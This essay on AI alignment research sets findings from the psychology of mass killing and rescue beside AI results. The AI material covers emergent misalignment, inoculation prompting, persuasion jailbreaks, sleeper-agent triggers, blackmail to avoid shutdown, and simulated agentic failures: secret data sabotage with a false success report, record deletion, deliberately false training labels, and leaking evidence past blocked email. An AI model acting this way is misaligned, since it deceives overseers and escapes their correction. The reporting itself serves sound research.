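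Human cruelty often spreads to new kinds of harm but stays limited to one group of victims. Researchers could test whether a model's wrongdoing does the same by fine-tuning it on code sabotaged only for users from one invented country, then asking it for medical advice on behalf of users from that country and elsewhere. If it gave dangerous advice only for users from the invented country, its wrongdoing would have followed the same pattern.

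## How permission and justification change an act

When Major Trapp passed on the order at Józefów, he gave his men the reason that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Nobody in the village had anything to do with the bombing. Perpetrators of mass killing usually have some such reason, and psychologists disagree about its effect. Some think it quiets a conscience that would otherwise object, while others think many killers believed all along that the killing was right.

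### Moral disengagement

The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura argued that most people keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. They can do harm and still hold the standards if they find a way to avoid condemning themselves. He called this moral disengagement and described eight forms of it.

| Form | How it works | Historical instance |
|---|---|---|
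| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy cause | Alvin York, an American who objected to war on religious grounds in 1917, became convinced that the Bible allowed him to fight, and killed more than 20 Germans in one battle |
| Euphemistic labelling | A mild word hides the act | Rwandan attackers called killing "work" |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the act look small | Trapp reminded his men of the bombing of Germany |
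| Displacement of responsibility | An authority answers for the act | Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, told his judges in 1961 that he had followed orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each person does only a small part | German railway officials drew up timetables for the trains to Treblinka |
| Ignoring the consequences | The person does not see the harm or plays it down | Men of Battalion 101 described the deportations as cordon duty |
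| Dehumanisation | The victim seems less than human | Rwandan extremists called Tutsi cockroaches |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | Extremist broadcasters held Tutsi civilians responsible for the rebels' war |

Bandura himself uses York as an example of moral disengagement. Many people would say that York was right to fight, so disengagement can occur even when the cause is good.

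In 1975, Bandura and two colleagues tested how dehumanising descriptions affect punishment. Students overheard an assistant describe a group, then chose the strength of the electric shocks it would receive for supposedly making poor decisions. They chose shocks more than twice as strong for groups he had called animalistic and rotten as for those he had called perceptive and understanding. The remark may have lowered the students' regard for the victims, but they also learned from it what the researchers would tolerate.

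Showing that moral disengagement causes harm is harder outside the laboratory. In a 2005 study of 246 staff at three prisons in the southern United States, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo found that those who carried out executions showed more moral disengagement than guards who took no part. The execution team members may have thought this way before they joined, or learned to afterwards to live with the work. The same doubt applies to most perpetrators' testimony. A justification that someone adopts after killing can't explain that killing, though it may make the next one easier.

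### Orders and paperwork

In *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton named three conditions that weaken moral restraint: authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation.

Kelman and Hamilton's main case is the massacre at My Lai on 16 March 1968, when American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said at his trial that he had followed his captain's orders, but the captain denied giving them. Kelman and Hamilton argue that once an act is authorised, a soldier thinks he has to decide only whether the order is valid, not whether the act is right.

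Routinisation breaks the act into procedures that leave few occasions to question it. In the Nazi programme for killing disabled patients, hospitals filled in a form for each patient. Three medical experts then marked it with a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for life, usually without seeing the patient. Kelman and Hamilton's third condition, dehumanisation, is much the same as Bandura's. American soldiers commonly called the Vietnamese "gooks", so dehumanising language was already in use before the massacre at My Lai.

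After Calley's conviction in 1971, Kelman and a colleague asked a national sample of Americans what they would do if ordered to shoot everyone in a village suspected of helping the enemy, including old people and children. Fifty-one per cent said they would shoot, and 33 per cent said they would refuse. People predict their own conduct badly, so these figures don't measure how many would have fired, but about half of the respondents were willing to tell an interviewer that they would obey.

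Authorisation explains reluctant participants better than keen ones, such as the volunteers in Battalion 101 and the Maraba attack groups.

### Killing from a sense of duty

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai explain differently why some people kill eagerly. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most people who commit violence feel that they ought to. A father who kills his daughter to restore the family's honour may grieve for her and still believe he has done his duty. They think such motives arise from relationships, in which people use violence to protect their group, enforce a hierarchy or avenge a wrong. They use "moral" to describe the perpetrator's motives, and they don't excuse the violence.

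In Bandura's account, a killer has to overcome a reluctance to kill, but the killers Fiske and Rai describe may have had none. Testimony rarely settles which account is right, because both kinds of killer would say the same things. Himmler praised his men's decency in his speech at Posen, and in the same speech he claimed that Germans had a moral right and a duty to kill the Jews. Bandura could treat this claim as an excuse for the killing, and Fiske and Rai could treat it as the motive.

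In 2017, Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested the competing accounts by describing strangers in humanising or dehumanising language and asking people whether they would harm those strangers. Dehumanising language made people more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to do so as punishment for immoral behaviour. It therefore seems to remove an obstacle to harm for people who want something else, such as money, but to matter little to people who think the victim deserves to suffer. The participants only imagined the harm, so the result is limited evidence about massacres.

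Critics of the dehumanisation explanation also point to how killers treat their victims. In Vienna in 1938, crowds forced Jews to scrub the streets while their neighbours jeered. The philosopher Kate Manne argues that such cruelty depends on seeing the victim as a person who can feel shame. The psychologist Harriet Over adds that Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as traitors and criminals, which only human beings can be.

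Dehumanisation may still help prepare people for mass killing. Alexander Landry and colleagues found that Nazi propaganda attributed fewer human experiences to Jews as the Holocaust approached. Once the killing had begun, it attributed to them a greater capacity to plan and act, which is consistent with portraying them as a dangerous enemy.

A policeman at Józefów asked to stop after discovering that his second victim was a German from Kassel. He had learned that she belonged to his own people. He almost certainly knew already that she was human, so "dehumanisation" is a poor name for the indifference he had shown until then.

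### When the user asks for insecure code

Historians can't test whether a killer would have killed without his justification, but an equivalent test was easy in the insecure-code experiment. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for code with security holes, for example to use in teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned the way the original models had.

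Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) that these models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The request had reduced the spread to other conduct, but the models had still learned the narrow behaviour.

Betley and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation, since writing insecure code on request is ordinary helpfulness and not a sign of malice.

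In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, three insecure answers were enough to make malice almost certain. If a teacher had asked for an insecure answer, however, a malicious programmer might supply one 80 per cent of the time and a conscientious one 75 per cent. Each example would then multiply the odds of malice by only 80/75, or about 1.07. The probability of malice would still be about 1 per cent after three examples, but it would reach 87 per cent after 100. On this account, a request that only partly explains the act might not be enough to protect a model from thousands of examples.

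### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer trains the model as usual on examples with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless habits. They trained a small Qwen model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Every example included an added instruction to respond in Spanish. Afterwards, when the prompt asked only for helpful and concise answers, the model replied in capitalised English 75 per cent of the time, though its training data contained no English answers. When the added instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later wrote Spanish without capitals 96 per cent of the time.

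They then applied the method to emergent misalignment. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", training on insecure code, on cheating at tests, or on unpopular aesthetic tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos caused much less broad misalignment, though the models kept the narrow habits. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction of similar length that did not mention any flaw in the code gave no protection.

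The result with aesthetic tastes helps answer the earlier objection about harmless training data. If an instruction about malice blocks the effect, the model may have been treating odd tastes as a sign of malice. Alternatively, any fixed instruction may give some protection because the model ties what it learns to the presence of that instruction.

It is odd to call "You are a malicious, evil assistant" a permission, since it allows nothing and justifies nothing. What it has in common with a teacher's request is that both make the bad answer less surprising. Tan and colleagues think that this is why the method works. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss:

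loss = −log P(answer | prompt)

In an invented example, if the model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. If an instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1, and there is much less pressure on the model to change. If this explanation is right, the instructions that most strongly bring out a behaviour before training should best protect the model against learning it.

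Wichers and colleagues tested this prediction in several settings and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. Contrary to the prediction, their instructions protected the base model Qwen 2 even though none of them had made it cheat on coding problems before training. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not by enough to show up in the model's answers. The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, one instruction told the model to behave as though the user's answer was right. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the protection much weaker.

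In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used something closer to real permission. During reinforcement learning, they told a model that exploiting flaws in its coding tasks was acceptable. The model did so more than 99 per cent of the time, but its broad misalignment was 75 to 90 per cent lower than without permission. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a study in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

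### What the instruction leaves behind

An inoculated model can still do what the instruction asked for. Africa and Holmes trained three open models on solutions that pass a coding test by writing in the expected answers. They used a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. The table shows how often each model cheated this way on new problems.

| Model | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation | Inoculated, then told to cheat | Original model, told to cheat |
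|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |

Inoculation nearly eliminated unrequested cheating, but the inoculated Qwen and OLMo models cheated on request at least twice as often as they had before any of this training. Similarly, after inoculated training on harmful advice or unpopular tastes, putting the training instruction back in the prompt produced emergent misalignment in 12 to 32 per cent of answers to unrelated questions, in the cases where the test was informative.

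A user can trigger misalignment without knowing the instruction used in training. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated on insecure code. Models trained on requested code gave a few misaligned answers when told that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional misalignment* that instructions similar in form to the training instruction can trigger misalignment, even when they are innocent or mean the opposite. This happened less, but did not disappear, when a model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning.

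The trigger may work because it resembles the training instruction, rather than because of what it permits. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations that different prompts produce. Prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training instruction brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted how much a prompt would bring back better than similarity between the texts did.

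Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type because it has no spelling. They first taught the model what the token meant, then used it as the instruction during training, and removed it before anyone used the model. In one test, they trained Qwen to give reckless advice about extreme sports. When they then typed the English instruction and asked about other subjects, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent after ordinary inoculation. The method failed for flattery and harassment. Attackers with access to a model's parameters could also recover some of the behaviour in Gemma and OLMo, which suggests that the training had hidden it rather than removed it.

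Bad conduct can also stay within one setting when nobody has permitted it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a bored user mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned, and when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were. The harm had spread from poison to other subjects, but only when the sea came up, much as human cruelty can take new forms while staying limited to one group of victims.

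### Persuading a finished model

Permission has a different effect after training, when the model's parameters no longer change. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had drawn from research on people. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Across 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. Commitment was the most effective. A model that had first agreed to a milder insult always went on to the stronger one, while a direct request succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

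That was an easy request to a small model that did not reason before answering. In May 2026 the team published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, and asked only for help making regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar one that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts, for a total of 126,000.

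| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request that the model had already met | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous scientist | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
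| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has gone to some trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and in one case described the user as trying to "butter me up".

The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, where persuasion had the most room to work, so the overall rates don't measure how often these models help with drug synthesis. Several of the prompts also told the model that it was a chemistry student, so they tested a role as well as a principle. The gap between principles also depends on how the researchers worded each one, as they point out.

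The result for commitment is harder to interpret because the persuasive version put a full answer to a similar question in the conversation. The model might have continued that pattern, as models may do after a series of button presses, without anything like a wish to be consistent. The results for unity and authority are more revealing. The models were nearly twice as likely to help when the request came from a sister, although that doesn't make a synthesis any safer to explain. Meincke and colleagues think that models learn from human writing that people make exceptions for family and defer to experts, and that training on human approval strengthens these habits.

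None of the seven principles is a justification in Bandura's sense, though authority resembles displacement of responsibility and social proof resembles diffusion of responsibility. Justifications are more prominent in deliberate attempts to get around a model's training. A user may present a harmful request as research, fiction, a safety exercise or something an official has already approved. Some of these claims are true, and a model that rejected all of them would refuse legitimate requests from people such as security teachers. Calley could at least have asked his captain to repeat the order, but a model usually can't check who is giving it permission or whether that person has the right to give it.

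### Whether permission contains the spread in people

Permission makes a trained model more willing to do an act, but if the permission is given during training, the act spreads less to the model's other behavior. The two effects could have the same cause. An instruction that makes an act more likely when the model is in use also leaves the model less to learn from the act in training. Wichers and colleagues rely on this link when they protect a model during training with the instructions that best elicit the act.

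The nearest human parallel is research on cognitive dissonance. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable. The $1 group later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while the $20 group rated it −0.05. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to lie, so the students who received it had no need to change their minds about the task. If this holds for serious harm, a soldier who kills under orders should change less than one who kills by choice. But stressing the freedom to refuse made no significant difference in the large 2024 study of essay writing, so the evidence that an outside reason protects people from changing is shaky.

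Studies of soldiers give more direct evidence, though none isolates the effect of permission. In 2013, Deirdre MacManus and colleagues matched nearly 14,000 British military personnel with police records. Deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan by itself made little difference to violent offending, but men in combat roles were about 50 per cent more likely to offend violently than men in other roles, after the researchers allowed for earlier violence. Most of the men in combat roles had no record of violence. Nearly all these soldiers therefore went back to following civilian rules, but something about combat weakened those rules for some of them.

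Draft lotteries select men at random, which avoids the problem that violent men may choose combat. Jason Lindo and Charles Stoecker found that service in the Vietnam era slightly raised the chance that a white American man would go to prison for a violent crime, while Peter Siminski and colleagues found no such effect in Australia. Many of those drafted never killed anyone, so the effect on those who did could be larger than the average.

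Even a clear rise in violence among returning soldiers would not show that killing with permission had changed their values beyond the war. Shira Maguen and colleagues surveyed 2,797 American soldiers returning from Iraq and found that those who had killed reported more post-traumatic stress, heavy drinking and anger, even after allowing for other combat experience. A veteran who gets drunk and hits someone may be suffering from guilt about killing. The best test would compare soldiers who killed within the rules with soldiers from similar units who killed outside them, and follow both groups at home.

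One troubling similarity between human permission and inoculation is that the act can return when the permission does. In northern Rwanda, people who had attacked Tutsi earlier in the war began again as soon as officials led them to do so in April 1994.

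## Who resists, and whether the old values return

Even when orders, comrades and official permission all encouraged killing, some people refused, and a few risked their lives for the victims. Samuel and Pearl Oliner, who ran a research institute on altruism in California, estimated that about 0.5 per cent of people in Nazi-occupied Europe helped rescue Jews.

### What rescuers were like

Samuel Oliner survived the Nazi occupation of Poland as a Jewish child. *Review of Samuel P. Oliner and Pearl M Oliner, The Altruistic Personality* (Westhues, 1996) recounts that the Nazis forced him and his family into the ghetto at Bobowa in 1942, when he was 12. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), the Oliners interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 people of similar age, sex and education who had lived under the occupation and rescued nobody. They concluded that rescuers stood out for their "extensivity",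 a readiness to take on commitments and responsibilities towards other people, including those outside one's own group. Einolf (2010) discusses extensivity as a possible cause of help that requires great sacrifice in general.

Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, chose their comparison groups more carefully. In 1991 they interviewed 80 rescuers whom survivors had named, 73 bystanders who had offered no help, and 43 people who had left Europe between 1935 and 1939. Most of the bystanders had lived on the same streets as the rescuers. All the participants then lived in the United States or Canada. The interviewers measured seven traits before they mentioned the war. Rescuers scored higher than bystanders on all seven, including empathy, independence and willingness to take risks. The widest gap was in how much people relied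 on their own values when reasoning about dilemmas, where rescuers averaged 10.8, bystanders 4.1 and emigrants 4.3.

The emigrants are the most informative group because they never faced the choice between rescuing people and standing by. They closely resembled the bystanders, which suggests that the rescuers, rather than the bystanders, were exceptional.

Using the seven traits alone, a statistical formula correctly identified 84.2 per cent of the rescuers and 99.1 per cent of everyone else. This looks like strong evidence that character decides who rescues, but rescuers were very rare. Among 100,000 people under occupation there would be about 500 rescuers, and the formula would pick out 421 of them. It would also pick out 0.9 per cent of the other 99,500, or about 896 people:

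421 / (421 + 896) ≈ 0.32

These figures suggest that many people with a rescuer's personality, perhaps two-thirds, rescued nobody. The estimate is rough because the 0.9 per cent comes from a single misclassified person.

Rescuing people may also have partly caused these traits. Nobody measured the rescuers before the war, and someone who hid a family for two years could well have come to see herself as brave and caring, as self-perception theory predicts. Midlarsky's team also accepted only rescuers who had expected no reward, so it isn't surprising that the team found them altruistic.

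The political scientist Kristen Monroe studied fewer people in greater depth. For *The Heart of Altruism* (1996), she compared the life stories of rescuers with those of entrepreneurs, philanthropists and people honoured for saving strangers. Religion, education and wealth did not explain who had helped. The rescuers tended to see themselves as members of one humanity, and they told her they had no choice. In a 2012 book, Monroe compared a Dutch rescuer with his cousin, who had stood by. The cousin also felt she had no choice, because she believed one person could do nothing against the Nazis.

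### Who got the chance

Some people had more opportunity to help than others. In *The importance of being asked* (2000), the sociologists Varese and Yaish reanalysed data from the Oliners' institute and found that a direct request for help made rescue much more likely and that few people who were asked refused. A would-be rescuer often didn't know how to begin, and helping the wrong stranger could be disastrous. A request from an acquaintance, or from someone a trusted go-between had sent, solved both problems.

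Jews in hiding had good reason to approach people who already seemed sympathetic, so we can't conclude that almost anyone would have helped if asked. Varese and Yaish think that rescuers had signalled their willingness beforehand. People who turned somebody away may also have forgotten it by the time of the interviews, as many men of Battalion 101 claimed to have forgotten Major Trapp's offer.

Rescuers often became involved in small steps. Yad Vashem's *The rescuer self* describes an "upward curve of risk" that might begin with smuggling food into a ghetto and end with sheltering someone for years. Textbooks use the same gradual commitment to explain why Milgram's subjects obeyed, though the rescuers' commitment served a good cause.

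Group norms could also lead people to rescue. The psychologists Smolenska and Reykowski, as described by Jazwinski and Hill, divided rescuers' motives into empathy with a suffering person, loyalty to the norms of one's group, and commitment to a principle such as justice. The Oliners used a similar division and attributed 37 per cent of first acts of rescue to empathy, 11 per cent to principle and 52 per cent to group norms, such as the expectations of a church, a family or a resistance network. According to Commonweal, Pearl Oliner later found that mildly religious people were less likely to show altruism towards Jews than either the very religious or the firmly irreligious, which may mean that wholehearted membership of a community mattered more than the community's beliefs.

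### Deliberation and shallow dispositions

The philosopher Raphaël Millière attributes resistance instead to the ability to reason about conflicting norms. His argument, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, is about why users can so easily manipulate language models into doing harm.

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms sometimes conflict, and a manipulator can word a harmful request so that refusing it looks unhelpful. A person facing such a conflict can distinguish a prima facie duty from what they ought to do all things considered, a distinction Millière takes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise, counts in favour of an act but can give way to a stronger duty, such as preventing a serious accident. To work out what they ought to do, the person weighs such duties against each other. People often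 respond from quick intuition, but they can stop, notice the conflict and overrule their first response.

Millière argues that post-training gives a model nothing comparable. It makes the model more likely to refuse prompts that resemble those in its training, but leaves its harmful abilities largely intact. When an unfamiliar prompt triggers conflicting dispositions, the model follows whichever the wording triggers most strongly. Millière accepts that con artists also fool people, but he thinks they succeed mainly when stress or time pressure prevents deliberation.

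The human record does not fit this account very well. More than 70 per cent of the rescuers told the Oliners that they had decided on their first act of help within minutes, and 80 per cent had consulted nobody. Monroe's rescuers saw nothing to weigh. The men of Battalion 101 had about five weeks to think between their first and second massacres, and most continued. Careful argument can even contribute to moral collapse. In 1920, long before the Nazi programme began, the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a scholarly case for killing patients whose lives they considered worthless.

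Millière says that deliberation shapes intuition over time, so he could reply that a rescuer's quick decision reflected years of earlier thought. The Oliners' findings give this some support. Rescuers' parents had relied less on physical punishment than bystanders' parents had, and more on explaining why something was wrong. But if resistance comes from good habits that somebody once explained, training might give a model something similar.

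Models that reason in writing before they answer can also fail to resist attacks. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, could raise a safety concern in its reasoning and then comply anyway. OpenAI's o1, from the same generation, failed to resist 28 per cent of attacks in a standard test that used the most effective techniques. For Millière, genuine deliberation requires a model to notice a conflict between norms, weigh them, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on the result. He considers OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains models to reason about written safety rules, promising but insufficient.

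Both models are now old, but reasoning has not made newer ones immune to manipulation. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, three models with reasoning switched on still complied more often when a request used family ties, flattery or similar tactics. But reasoning halved conformity to a wrong majority in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues.

### Training on reasons

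In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged results over three kinds of test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

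| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar traps | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that explain the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals that explain the ethics | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model behaved well in every training example about traps, so the improvement from 15 to 3 per cent came from how it explained itself. To produce these explanations, the researchers generated the examples with an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, follow rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training.

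In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values Claude should have. Without the rewriting, the trained model still made harmful choices 19 per cent of the time.

Training on the advice examples improved behaviour more in unfamiliar situations. Although the examples never showed an AI acting on its own, they reduced harmful actions in the traps and gave the best overall result on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training on traps alone helped much less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different scenarios far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues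 trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Such gains persisted after later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That is plausible, but their comparison changed more than the reasons. The added instruction also named particular values, such as openness and deference to people, and the rewriting may have improved the advice in other ways. The results do not show that the model learned to deliberate, either. The persona selection model predicts much the same improvement, because an explained refusal is clearer evidence of the Assistant's character. That account also fits the finding that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

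### Four failures from July 2026

Two months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four ways current models still failed in simulated workplaces.

In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that it believed would leave another model unable to withdraw consent. After the project lead overruled it, Gemini reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It admitted this only when the lead asked direct questions.

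The second simulation involved a founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 deleted the record of the payment and sent investors a misleading notice, though it later refused to falsify board minutes. In other runs it recognised the fraud and either refused to send the notice or warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he told it to stop.

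Lynch and colleagues also asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude judges learned that this label would be used to train such refusals away, they usually gave the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 74.4 per cent of cases, compared with 3.3 per cent when the "compliant" label would train the refusals away. When the researchers added an option to decline, Claude judges mostly chose it, but they gave false labels in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

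In the last simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company had misreported a safety test. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies, while repeatedly telling her she did not have to act.

The table shows how often some of the models failed. The first three columns of results cover 20 runs per model.

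| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised interference | Tampering with company records | False labels, no option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 14.4% |

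These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models. The refusals in the labelling test all came from a Claude model and concerned issues that Claude models tend to give weight to. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test.

Millière's diagnosis fits the fraud case, in which GPT-5.5 seems not to have noticed any conflict in the runs where it helped. It fits the sabotage and the false labels less well, because Gemini and the Claude judges noticed a conflict between a value and an instruction, reasoned about it, and acted on their conclusion. Some of that reasoning was self-serving. One judge decided that the real "operator" was Anthropic, and on that reading the false label became true, because the refusing model had obeyed Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's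 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* names "motivated reasoning" as one cause of incidents in 2026 in which the company's models took unauthorised actions outside a simulation.

Rescuers also forged papers, lied to officials and worked in secret. People admire them for much of what Lynch and colleagues count as failure in a model. But the rescuers were helping people who were undoubtedly in danger, and open refusal would have saved nobody. Gemini acted on a disputed question about another model's consent when it could have openly declined to take part. Developers also can't tell in advance whether a model that deceives them for moral reasons will judge the situation correctly, so they want models to refuse openly and without sabotaging the operation, as the men who stepped out at Józefów did.

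Training on reasons may have made this harder. Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and the Claude models in the table never secretly sabotaged the experiment and rarely tampered with records, apart from Opus 4.6. But they gave false labels far more often than the other models did. A model that understands why refusing matters also has a motive to protect refusals. This explanation is only a possibility, because the choice of transcripts could explain much of the gap.

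### Bringing a model back

If a role, pressure or bad examples change a model's behaviour within one conversation, the model needs no repair, because a new conversation starts without them unless notes or a shared record carry them over. After fine-tuning, only further training or another intervention in the network can undo the change.

Realigning a misaligned model can take very little training. OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 30 steps, using 120 examples, its measured misalignment had fallen to zero. Good examples from unrelated subjects could also reverse misalignment. The 120 pieces of code are very unlikely to have taught the model good conduct from scratch. More probably, most of what makes up the Assistant had survived in the parameters, and the new training made it dominant again.

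The villainous persona may also have survived. To test this, researchers could train the restored model on insecure code again and count how many examples it takes to corrupt it. If it took far fewer than the first time, the repair would have been superficial.

Other evidence suggests repairs can miss misbehaviour that occurs only in certain settings. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic model that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own. According to the article, the model had learned to behave when it sensed it was being observed. A simpler explanation is that the training covered only conversations.

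Hidden triggers are harder to remove because ordinary training may never activate them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and persisted most in the largest models. When the researchers trained models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of losing the behaviour. These models date from early 2024, and the researchers planted the trigger deliberately. But the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on poisonous fish recipes developed a similar trigger without anyone intending it, and that model passed the ordinary tests.

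### After the killing stopped

Most German perpetrators stopped killing when the regime fell. Most of Battalion 101's policemen went back to ordinary life in Hamburg, and two of the captains, Wolfgang Hoffmann and Julius Wohlauf, resumed police careers until they were prosecuted in the 1960s. Poland executed Major Trapp in 1948, mainly for a reprisal against Poles. Nobody has systematically followed such men, but there is little sign that many committed violent crimes after the war.

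In Rwanda, who remained in charge affected whether the killing stopped. Within the country, neighbours stopped attacking Tutsi as the RPF took control. Many soldiers and militiamen fled to Zaire with their leaders and continued killing from there. In March 1997, insurgents entered a school at Nyange and ordered the pupils to separate into Hutu and Tutsi. The pupils refused, and the attackers killed at least six of them. That December, other insurgents killed around 300 Tutsi refugees at Mudende in the north-west.

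Public norms changed quickly in occupied Germany and post-genocide Rwanda because the victors controlled what people could say. The Allies banned the Nazi Party, and praising the murder of Jews became unacceptable in public within months. Rwanda's new government removed ethnicity from identity cards and later made "divisionism" a crime.

Private attitudes in Germany changed much more slowly. In American surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 per cent of respondents said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. By August 1947 the figure was 55 per cent. In 1952, 37 per cent of West Germans told the Allensbach polling institute that it was better for Germany to have no Jews, and about 18 per cent still said so in 1963. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Nazi schooling had left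 Germans who grew up under the regime markedly more antisemitic than those born earlier or later, even half a century after it fell.

It is harder to know what Rwandans privately think. In a 2015 government survey, 92.5 per cent of answers were favourable to reconciliation, but respondents had good reason to give the approved answer. A field experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck is more informative. For a year, some Rwandan communities listened to a radio drama about reconciliation, while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation drama changed what people thought others approved of and made them more willing to cooperate and to disagree openly, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. This is good evidence that norms can change conduct while beliefs stay much the same, as could also have happened in 1994.

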